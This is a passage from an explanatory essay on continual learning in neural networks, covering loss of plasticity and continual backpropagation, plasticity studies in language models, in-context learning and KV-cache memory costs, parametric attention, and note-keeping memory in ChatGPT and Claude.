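The main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dohare and colleagues took its categories in pairs, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next pair, except those in the output layer, which were reset to zero. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a network that could still learn as well as it did at the start should have scored about the same on the 2,000th task as on the first.

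The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, where guessing gives 50%. A preprint of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, so the error rate roughly doubled. At 77%, the deep network did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and only adds up weighted pixels. With some learning rates, the deep network ended up doing worse than the linear one.

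In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train it on all the earlier kinds. At each stage, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same images. The original network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds of object. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's, even though it had trained for much longer.

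The most dramatic failure occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to fine-tune language models on human ratings. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. The floor and the task never changed, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole cause.

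### Dead units and large weights

After the first task, a network's weights are no longer small random numbers. Since nothing else about the learner changes, Dohare and colleagues looked for useful properties that the starting weights have and later lose. They used a test that needed less computation, with 800 tasks. In each task, the network had to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a new way.

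Up to 25% of the network's hidden units died in this test. A hidden unit typically outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. The slope is zero there too, so gradient descent can't change the unit's incoming weights to revive it. Rupam Mahmood, a co-author, says the share of dead units can reach 90% over long periods of learning, according to Amii, an AI research institute in Alberta.

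The weights also grew. Large weights tend to make the loss steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and no single learning rate suits both. Meanwhile, the outputs of different units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

Here p_k is roughly the share of the layer's activity in the k-th independent direction. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, but shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give only 1.06. A layer with thousands of units can therefore behave like one with only a few.

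These changes are only part of the explanation. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, increased the loss of plasticity without noticeably worsening the three measurements. Plasticity fell even further with Adam, a very widely used optimiser, and about 60% of the units died.

### Resetting the least useful units

Continual backpropagation keeps adding small doses of the randomness that the network had at the start. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent, and the new algorithm leaves that part alone. After each ordinary update, it also updates a utility score for every hidden unit i:

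u_i ← β · u_i + (1 − β) · |h_i| · Σ_k |w_ik|

Here h_i is the unit's output and w_ik is the weight on its connection to unit k in the next layer. The score is a running average, and with β set to 0.99 it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. A unit gets a low score if its output or its outgoing weights are close to zero.

Resets are rare. Each update adds a small fraction ρ of the number of eligible units to a counter, and when the counter passes 1, the algorithm resets the eligible unit with the lowest utility. In the test with 100 kinds of object, ρ was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units. The counter rose by about 0.005 per update, so the algorithm reset one unit in that layer roughly every 200 updates.

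The following example has four hidden units, each connected to two units in the next layer. The counter has just passed 1. As in the ImageNet experiment, units become eligible once they are more than 100 updates old.

| Unit | Age in updates | Typical output | Outgoing weights | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 and −0.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 5,000 | 0.1 | 3.0 and −1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.02 and −0.01 | 0.15 |
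| D | 40 | 1.0 | 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.02 |

The algorithm resets C because the next layer hardly uses it, even though C has the largest output. Removing C changes the inputs to the next two units by only 0.1 and 0.05, whereas removing A would change them by 2 and 1. The algorithm then gives C new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect at first. Because the unit still produces an output, gradient descent can move its outgoing weights away from zero if that reduces the loss.

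D has an even lower score, but it is too young to reset. A new unit's outgoing weights and utility both start at zero, so without a grace period the algorithm would keep resetting the newest unit before it had learned anything. Even if D's output and weights had been constant from the start, its running average would have reached only a third of its final value after 40 updates.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a variant of continual backpropagation that bases a unit's utility on how much its output varies. A unit that outputs 5 on every input has low utility because it only adds a constant to the next layer. When the variant removes such a unit, it adjusts the next layer to make up for the missing constant.

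With continual backpropagation, the network that learned 100 kinds of object no longer fell behind a fresh one. On the ImageNet pairs, the method outperformed every alternative over 5,000 tasks. The walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps, but in that experiment the algorithm also needed a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, it was very sensitive to its settings.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their results are less clear-cut, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, also kept the network learning on the ImageNet pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. On the scrambled digits, the penalty only slowed the decline. Sutton accepts that others may find better solutions, but according to Amii, he thinks the method at least shows that the problem can be solved.

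### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own laboratory, Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton's co-founder is Khurram Javed, a former student. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts.

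The case for constant learning rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. In a talk that Amii (2023) summarised, Javed argued that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. It therefore has to use an approximation and keep revising it as its circumstances change.

The Nature paper includes a small version of this situation. A learner with five hidden units is trained to imitate a network with 100 while the inputs slowly change. Five units can't match the larger network on all inputs, so the learner has to keep adjusting to the current ones. With ordinary training, it did this well at first and then worse and worse.

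The hypothesis applies to any agent that is small compared with its world, so a transformer is no worse off than another network of the same size. The results in the Nature paper don't point to attention as the cause either. Its networks lost plasticity even though they had no attention layers, and the same networks kept learning under a different training rule, so their loss of plasticity came from how they were trained.

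Sutton uses "architecture" to mean the organisation of a whole agent. *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent with a model of the world, planning and a separately learned step size for every weight, and nothing in that description rules out a transformer as one of the parts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* gives a different impression, because Patel, who interviewed Sutton, summarises the strongest version of his position as the view that language models will need "some new architecture" to learn on the job. Sutton's objections to language models go beyond plasticity, so a transformer that never lost it would not satisfy him. Sequoia Capital reports his estimate that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he thinks systems that imitate people cannot judge their own output.

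His claim that forgetting is "totally curable" goes further than the Nature experiments. Sequoia Capital links the claim to the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but in the ImageNet test the network never went back to old tasks, and in the test with 100 kinds of object it kept training on the old ones. Resetting idle units also doesn't stop gradient descent from overwriting the busy ones. The two-weight network in the previous section has no hidden units to reset, so it would still lose fact A.

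*Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024) presents a related method that targets both problems. It makes smaller changes to the useful parts of a network and adds larger random ones to the rest. This shows that the idea of utility can extend to forgetting, but calling the method a complete cure would require evidence from much larger models.

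### Plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues did not study language models because a systematic study takes thousands of times as much computation as training one network, and training a single language model can cost millions of dollars. Hernandez-Garcia has since taken up the question at the AI company Zyphra. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained ordinary GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary.

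The models trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was never part of the cycle, to test how quickly its errors fell. The copy was then discarded so that Vietnamese remained new to the original model.

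All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, but the model with 83 million weights improved for seven cycles before it began to decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size lets it train on about 77% more tokens before the decline begins. At 1 billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens.

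Some researchers have suggested that artificially sharp breaks between tasks cause loss of plasticity, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that common techniques such as layer normalization and weight decay reduce it. Zyphra's models used both techniques and still lost plasticity. Three of the smaller models also did so when trained on all eight languages mixed together, with no breaks.

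The effects are small, however, and differences between languages often hid them, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had to smooth the curves to find the turning points. They also compared each model with itself after one cycle, not with a fresh network, so a decline does not mean that starting over would have been better. If the formula held for a model with 100 billion weights, the decline would begin after about 81 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates from models over 300 times smaller, but it suggests that forgetting would become a problem for a self-updating assistant long before this kind of plasticity loss did. Reinforcement learning may be riskier, given how the walking robot collapsed.

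Nobody appears to have published a test of continual backpropagation on a large language model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy but do not try it. *CBPNet* (2025) uses it only in a small add-on block for devices with limited computing power, which is very different from training a language model end to end. The method should be easy to add to a transformer's feed-forward networks, since these have the kind of hidden units it was designed for.

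Whether continual backpropagation would help is less certain. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, which is the problem this method addresses. But the model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, and its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. Some attention heads had also begun to attend almost evenly to the whole text or to very few tokens. Resetting units in the feed-forward networks would not repair those heads directly. A method that resets individual weights, as in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2025), could reach them, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe its effect on such heads as an open question.

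A simpler remedy has better evidence. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that language models gained more from later fine-tuning when they were pretrained with stronger weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Some models that looked worse after pretraining were better after fine-tuning. This remedy also leaves the transformer's design unchanged.

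### Keeping recent examples in the input

One experiment suggests that attention can protect plasticity. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) gave a transformer a buffer of the 100 most recent examples with their answers. Unlike in ordinary replay, these examples are part of the input every time the network makes a prediction. Training still changes the weights as usual.

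| Problem | Length | Feed-forward network without buffer | Transformer with buffer | Recurrent and feed-forward networks with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a fixed network as inputs slowly change | 1,000 tasks, 10,000 examples each | Lost plasticity | Kept improving | No clear sign of learning |
| Reading digits with scrambled pixels | 7,000 tasks, 60,000 images each | Lost plasticity | Kept improving | Not tested |
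| Predicting future rewards in a ten-state random process | 5,000 tasks, 500 steps each | Lost plasticity | Kept improving | No sign of learning |

On the digits, the transformer had about 70,000 weights and overtook a feed-forward network with about 8 million. Wang, Chandra and Zhang suspect it learned a general procedure for working out each task from the examples in its input, so its weights hardly had to change when the task did. They call this an unproven conjecture, and they don't know why learning such a procedure would preserve plasticity. They did not compare their method with continual backpropagation or any other remedy for lost plasticity, and they shrank the digit images to 7 by 7 pixels to save computation.

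The experiment's design leaves other explanations open. The transformer consisted only of attention layers, so it had none of the max(0, z) units that can die. The experiment didn't include a transformer without a buffer for comparison, and in the first problem the tested transformer's learning rate was a hundredth of the plain feed-forward network's. The recurrent and feed-forward networks with buffers never learned the tasks, so their failure is weak evidence of how they would lose plasticity.

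Sutton would probably not count the buffer as a cure. In slides also titled *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare call replay buffers "an acknowledgement that DL [deep learning] doesn't work". The criticism has some merit, because the network in this experiment needs access to recent examples whenever it makes a prediction. But it adapted to thousands of new tasks in a row, which the feed-forward network without a buffer could not do.

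The result is compatible with Zyphra's. A hundred examples can give a lot of information about a small regression problem, whereas Vietnamese does not fit into Zyphra's context of 2,048 tokens, so the model has to store most of it in its weights. A transformer may therefore stay adaptable as long as its input contains what it needs for the current task, even if training new knowledge into its weights becomes gradually harder.

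## Learning inside the context window

An obvious reply to critics who say a frozen model cannot learn is that it already learns from the examples in its context. If the context window were long enough, it might keep reading and improving for years without the forgetting and loss of plasticity that come with new training.

### How a fixed network can learn

In 2021, Xie and colleagues at Stanford proposed that in-context learning in language models is approximate Bayesian inference, or updating probabilities based on evidence. On this view, pretraining gives the model a stock of possible tasks, and the examples in the prompt indicate which one it faces.

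Suppose a prompt lists countries, each followed by a city. Before the first example, the model assigns an 80% probability to the rule "capital" and 20% to "largest city". The first line reads "Australia: Sydney". People listing capitals might write Sydney by mistake 2% of the time, while people listing largest cities might write it 90% of the time. Multiplying each rule's initial probability by these rates gives 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for "capital" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "largest city". The probability of "largest city" is now 0.18 / 0.196, or about 92%, so the model should continue "Brazil" with São Paulo. It doesn't have to calculate these products explicitly, as long as its outputs roughly match the resulting probabilities.

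The other account compares attention with gradient descent. Suppose the context contains inputs x_j with their answers y_j, and we want to fit a linear rule with weights w to them. If w starts at zero and the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent gives w = η Σ_j y_j x_j. The prediction for a new input x is then

w · x = η Σ_j y_j (x_j · x)

This is attention without the exponential, with x_j as the keys, y_j as the values and x as the query. For example, the two-weight network in the section on forgetting needed the weights 3 and −1 to hold both of its facts. We can instead leave its weights unchanged and put two examples in the context, (1, 0) with the answer 3 and (0, 1) with the answer −1. With η = 1, the formula gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2 for the input (1, 1), the right answer to fact A.

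Von Oswald and colleagues worked out this correspondence in 2022 and found that small transformers trained on such problems behave much as it predicts. This result is weaker evidence about a commercial model reading a contract, since that model uses full attention and was not trained on simple pairs of numbers. Both accounts also suggest limits. Bayesian inference can only choose among hypotheses that the model can represent, and in the gradient-descent account each additional step of descent requires another layer.

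### Continual learning as one long sequence

Lee, Son and Kim (2023), in *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling*, used in-context learning as a method for continual learning, in which a model sees a stream of examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_T, y_T), and then has to answer new questions. They wrote the examples and a new question x as one sequence, x₁, y₁, …, x_T, y_T, x, and trained a transformer to predict what comes next. Gradient descent trains the network beforehand on many other streams, and the network then learns from a new stream only by reading it.

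In the main experiments, each stream contained 20 tasks, one after another, with five examples of each. In the image tests, a task was a single class, such as one Chinese character or one celebrity's face. The small, four-layer transformer was trained on 800,000 streams. The test streams used classes that had never appeared in training, and each class got a random label, so the network could not succeed by remembering labels from training.

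The main competing method, OML, updates part of its network by gradient descent as it reads the stream. Khurram Javed, who later co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, developed it with Martha White. Lee and colleagues also tested the Linear Transformer, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state. The table gives the error rates Lee and colleagues reported on new classes.

| Images | Tasks per stream | Transformer | Linear Transformer | OML |
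|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese handwriting (CASIA) | 20 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Chinese handwriting (CASIA) | 100 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Celebrity faces | 20 | 30.0% | 32.4% | 42.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 100 | 40.5% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot) | 20 | 13.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 20 | 82.8% | 83.4% | 89.9% |

The standard transformer beat OML on all four image collections. It also did better on three problems whose answers were numbers or pixels: reconstructing sine waves, estimating how far an image had been rotated, and filling in the lower half of a picture. Two methods designed for learning new classes were much better than the transformer on Omniglot, where they got 3.8% wrong, and somewhat better on CIFAR-100.

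The first and last rows show that, at least in this experiment, the transformer failed to learn from context because its training had too little variety. CIFAR-100 provided only 60 classes for training, and the transformer learned them so thoroughly that it made no errors on training streams. On new classes it was wrong 82.8% of the time, compared with 95% for guessing. When the same design was trained on more than 6,000 classes of handwriting, it learned new characters almost perfectly.

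The test was still narrow, since the new tasks were always of the same kind as the old ones and even the longer streams had only 500 examples. *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, a 2023 survey of the field, describes the approach as promising but concludes that handling streams of millions of examples would need a breakthrough in sequence modelling.

Critics have two reasons to doubt that longer context windows will be enough. The first is that a window cannot hold all the material a lifetime of learning requires. The second is that a network with fixed weights cannot form new concepts from that material, however much of it fits. An unlimited window would answer only the first objection.

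### What a year of context costs

The first objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a model with 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) of width 128. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. If each number takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, the cache for one token needs

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

A million tokens therefore take about 328 GB. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would process 12.5 million in 250 working days, and its cache would grow to about 4.1 TB. Storing that cache for a single user would take 52 chips with 80 GB of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the model. By the end of the year, every layer would also have to compare each new token with 12.5 million earlier ones.

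This model already saves memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share a key and a value. If each of its 64 query heads had its own key and value, the year's cache would be 33 TB. Each of the other memory-saving methods in the table starts from 4.1 TB, the size of the cache with grouped-query attention.

| Change to the model | Cache after a year | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
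| Store each number in 4 bits | 1.0 TB | Keys and values become less precise |
| Let 60 of the 80 layers see only the latest 4,096 tokens | 1.0 TB | Only 20 layers can look further back |
| Merge every ten cache entries into one | 0.4 TB | Details disappear |
| Use linear attention in every layer | 21 MB | All tokens share one small matrix per head |

The first three changes shrink the cache by a constant factor, so it still grows every day. Only linear attention stops the growth, and it uses 21 MB, as much as an ordinary cache needs for 64 tokens. Sparse attention saves computation by looking up only a few entries for each new token, but a version that chooses those entries afresh each time still has to keep the whole cache somewhere.

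Operators can also move material from the context into the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a document as it made with the document in its context. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, speeds this up by using a second network to produce LoRA weights for a document directly. Both methods again raise the question of how the new weights affect old knowledge.

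### A memory of fixed size

For an agent that runs indefinitely, a tenfold reduction in resource use only postpones the problem. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) conclude in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* that the cache must be removed. Their position paper relies on two mathematical case studies and other people's results, and reports no new experiments.

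They start from the idea that attention is already a small learning problem. Each key-value pair in the context is a training example, the query is a test question, and the output is the predicted answer. Ordinary attention solves the problem by keeping all the examples. If the keys and queries all have length one, it is equivalent to Nadaraya–Watson regression, a statistical method from the 1960s. This method predicts a weighted average of past answers, with the most weight on the most similar cases. Statisticians call it nonparametric because it predicts directly from the data rather than from a fixed set of parameters.

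McDermott and colleagues then add their conditions. The agent reads an endless stream of tokens, its hardware never grows, it has no unlimited external storage, and any part of the stream may matter later. Under these conditions it cannot keep everything. They argue that it can't just drop the less important tokens either, and give a short program as an example:

x ← 5, y ← x + 5, x ← 3, z ← y + x

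The correct value of z is 13. If the model has lost the third instruction, it will take x to be 5 and arrive at 15. The memory therefore has to merge old tokens into a summary of fixed size. Parametric attention does this with a set of numbers θ (not the model's trained weights this time) that the model updates after every token:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − β · ∇L(θ_{t−1}; k_t, v_t)

L measures how badly the memory predicts the value v_t from the key k_t, ∇L is its slope, and β is the size of the step. The numbers in the memory are a kind of fast weights. In the simplest case, linear attention, the model adds the product of each new value and key to a matrix, then multiplies that matrix by the query to get an answer.

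The program doesn't quite prove the point about dropping tokens. When a transformer reads the last instruction, its upper layers can work out that z is 13 and store the result in the cache entry for that position. The model can then drop the earlier instructions. The example only rules out dropping a token before the model has used it, but an agent often can't know in advance what it will need.

A fixed memory also has a familiar weakness. Suppose its values are single numbers, so θ is a pair of numbers starting at (0, 0). The memory first stores 5 under the key (1, 0), then 8 under the similar key (0.6, 0.8).

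| Update rule | θ after both updates | Answer for first key (should be 5) | Answer for second key (should be 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention: add value × key | (9.8, 6.4) | 9.8 | 11 |
| Delta rule: add error × key | (8, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| Exact solution | (5, 6.25) | 5 | 8 |

The delta rule corrects the memory's current error. Before the second update, the memory returns 3 for the second key, which is 5 too low, so the rule adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The memory then returns exactly the right value for the new key but the wrong one for the old key. This is catastrophic forgetting inside the running model. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and again recommend replay, with updates that cover a batch of recent pairs or return to pairs that the memory got wrong.

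Capacity is the other constraint, since a 128 × 128 matrix can store at most 128 unrelated keys without interference. A small neural network can hold more complicated relationships than a matrix, but updating it takes much more computation. One compromise, LaCT, uses ordinary attention for recent tokens and updates a larger memory once per block of text.

The two case studies show why a memory should not be judged only by how exactly it stores its key-value pairs. In the first, McDermott and colleagues make ordinary attention more and more selective, until it returns the value of the single closest key. Its recall is then perfect, but it can only repeat a value it has already stored. The second uses linear attention with a single head, where each token's key and value are fixed multiples of the same vector. If every key is 2x and every value is 6x, for example, the value is always three times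 the key, whatever the text. A memory that learned this relationship perfectly would contain no information about the text. A better learning rule could therefore make the model worse, unless pretraining also gives the memory a useful task to learn. McDermott and colleagues list the choice of that task as an open question.

Whether lifelong learning "requires" parametric attention depends on the conditions. An endless stream of experience cannot fit in finite memory, so it has to be compressed somehow. But a model could also do this by writing summaries, or an operator could fine-tune it every night. McDermott and colleagues answer that external notes preserve events without turning them into reusable knowledge, and that an agent cannot reread a lifetime of notes before every action. This is a reasonable objection to notes, but it doesn't rule out nightly fine-tuning, which they leave aside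 because they study only learning in context. An assistant also doesn't have to run forever, and a year's cache of 4.1 TB is very expensive but finite.

There is little evidence so far that parametric attention can adequately replace a growing cache. McDermott and colleagues concede that most tests have used models with at most about 8 billion weights. The Linear Transformer that Lee and colleagues tested is also parametric, and its disadvantage on celebrity faces doubled from 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points when the streams became five times as long. A growing cache is a design limit for anyone with a fixed amount of memory, but the known ways to remove it lose some of the information it would have kept.

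### Whether a frozen network can form new concepts

Some critics think a transformer with frozen weights would fail even if memory were no constraint, because it can't imitate the process by which a learner improves. Their thought experiment uses a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error and adjusts its weights as it plays. A transformer trains on a record of the program's entire training, from random moves to expert play. It then has to continue from the middle of such a record with its own weights frozen.

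The transformer could probably copy a beginner, an expert and much of the progress between them. The critics doubt that it would keep improving past anything in the record, as the real program would. The program improved through millions of weight changes, each building on the last, and the transformer would have to reproduce their effect using only its internal activity. A perfect imitator that searched through all possible programs would find the learning algorithm itself, but nobody can run that search, and training a transformer searches only the programs a transformer can carry out.

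If each layer does the equivalent of one step of gradient descent, an 80-layer model can take at most about 80 successive steps before it outputs a token. A longer context provides more examples, but it doesn't increase the number of steps because it doesn't add layers.

The same argument applies to ideas. A language model could be trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. The concepts in those textbooks build on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and what they do to vectors. A student who returns to a hard chapter after a month finds it easier because studying has changed her brain. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to build up the whole chain of concepts through its layers again when it returns to the chapter. The critics therefore expect it to fail at any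 question that goes much beyond the textbooks.

The most direct reply is that once the model has worked out what a matrix does, it can write an explanation into the context, which carries the result from the last layer back to the first. Critics answer that this explanation is just more text of the kind found in textbooks. If the best existing textbooks can't convey eigenvectors in one pass, there is no reason to expect the model's own notes to do so.

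Defenders think this underrates what training could do. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for producing explanations that suit its early layers, and for noticing when it has misunderstood something and trying another approach. The network is also not entirely fixed. McDermott and colleagues point out that attention can be viewed as a feed-forward network whose weights are the cached keys and values, and those change with every token. The critics' best answer is that the entries available to the lower layers have had little processing, so a concept that took all the layers to build is not available to the lower layers, where work on the next concept has to start.

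The published experiments don't settle this. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the learning histories of reinforcement learning agents, a method they called algorithm distillation. The transformers then improved at new tasks with their weights frozen. But the new tasks closely resembled the old ones, so the transformers may have learned what good play looks like rather than how to discover it. A better test would use histories that end before the agents reach their best performance, then check whether the transformer outperforms everything in its training data.

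Even if the critics are right, the problem comes from freezing the weights. The critics accept that a system could learn continually if a program collected its experiences and kept running gradient descent on them, and that system could be a transformer. Some defenders also question how much a useful system needs to form new concepts, given how many it already has from pretraining.

### Python for a model from 1930

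Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came fairly close to the textbook experiment. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They then tested models of this kind on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. They put a few example programs in the context and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem.

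The historical models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web. All of their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the context included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, it could have found a one-character change by chance.

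These results look much like what the critics would predict, since the models recombined what they were given and did not get far beyond it. But the scores also rose slowly with model size, which favours the optimists, and talkie had serious handicaps. Scanning errors garbled words throughout its training text. In a separate test, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some later text had also got into talkie's training data, including information about the United Nations. A few sample programs are also much less help than a textbook that explains what a program is. Testing whether the ability stops at small changes would require a far larger historical model, trained to reason and given a real textbook.

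### Failures well inside the window

Recent models also have trouble learning new material that easily fits in the window. *CL-bench* (Dou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks built on 500 contexts. Each task requires a model to learn something from the context that it could not have learned in pretraining, such as an unfamiliar set of rules or a procedure. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so this result no longer reflects the state of the art. A task also counts as solved only if the answer passes every check, and there are about 17 checks per task, so many of the failed answers may have been mostly right.

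The contexts average 10,400 tokens and the longest have 65,000, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026). Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for 30 times as much as the longest. The study also tried twelve methods for helping models learn from a context, and they did little better than supplying the whole text. Missing information was rarely the reason, since the study traced 95.5% of the items in its task specifications to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements.

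These failures seem more likely to come from training than from the cache, which holds every token of the text. Developers have trained models on enormous amounts of text that is easier to predict with prior knowledge, and on far fewer problems that can be solved only by learning unfamiliar rules on the spot. Lee's small transformers improved dramatically when their training contained more variety. But no one has yet shown that more variety would improve results on CL-bench. That benchmark also stops at 65,000 tokens, so it doesn't measure how well a model would use a million, let alone the 12.5 million of a working year.

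Even if a model used its window perfectly, nothing would pass from the context into the weights by itself, which is the problem Pathway describes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that brains have no such sharp boundary, because connections between neurons change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime.

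## Agents that keep notes between sessions

The easiest way for an agent to carry information from one session to the next is to write it down. Software saves text to a file or database while the model works, and later puts some of it back into the context window. The model's weights stay fixed, so new notes don't overwrite what it learned in training, and the window only has to hold the notes relevant to the current task. Hundreds of millions of people already use a product that works this way.

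### What ChatGPT and Claude write down

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, from April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. The model added to it during a chat, usually after an explicit cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The list missed most of what users mentioned in passing, and its entries went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes a synthesis of the chat history. The 2026 version is built on dreaming and also revises entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

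According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, when the user starts a new chat, ChatGPT looks for stored context only when it is likely to improve the response. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Whatever ChatGPT finds has to be included in the model's input.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the model gives a general checklist. Memory adds only the names of the diver's camera, housing and two kinds of flash. With these, the model uses its existing skills and a web search to recommend a particular trigger and to warn that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes.

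Anthropic's Claude has similar features. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a profile that the software compiles from past conversations and inserts at the start of each new one. This could well work alongside the database lookup from the first section. A programming project can also have a file called CLAUDE.md, which the coding agent loads in every session, much as a new employee reads an onboarding document. If a long session fills the context window, a step called compaction replaces the transcript with a summary of a few thousand tokens, meant to preserve key decisions, file changes and unfinished tasks.

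Chats can also change a model's weights, but more slowly. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. But the company decides when to train and on what, and the result is a new model for everyone, not one that has learned a particular user's job.

### Patel's saxophone students

Patel (2025) argues that written instructions cannot replace practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose a teacher instead sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote down what went wrong. The next student would read the notes and try to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thinks users can teach a language model only by this method.

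Patel's evidence comes from more than a hundred hours spent building tools for his podcast. He rates the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions improve after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement does not carry over to the next session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often reverses an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the compacted summary left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

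In the essay-writing example, saving the whole session and loading it again would be a simpler remedy than the one he suggests. The weights were fixed during that session too, so everything the model had picked up about his style came from the text in its window, and reloading that text would put the model back where it was. The summary loses the improvement, and people use summaries because full transcripts are long and take a lot of computation to process, so the limit comes from how the model is deployed.

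Unlike a language model, the saxophone students are also all beginners. A professional who reads "play slightly behind the beat" can do it at once, because she already has the skill and only needs to know how to use it. A model trained on a vast amount of edited prose is often in the same position. Patel's argument is strongest for skills that a model lacks and nobody can put into words.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree. He also thinks that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that no company yet offers this as an easy-to-use feature. One *AI 2027* author expected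 flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. That scenario starts with weekly and then daily fine-tuning on data from real work.

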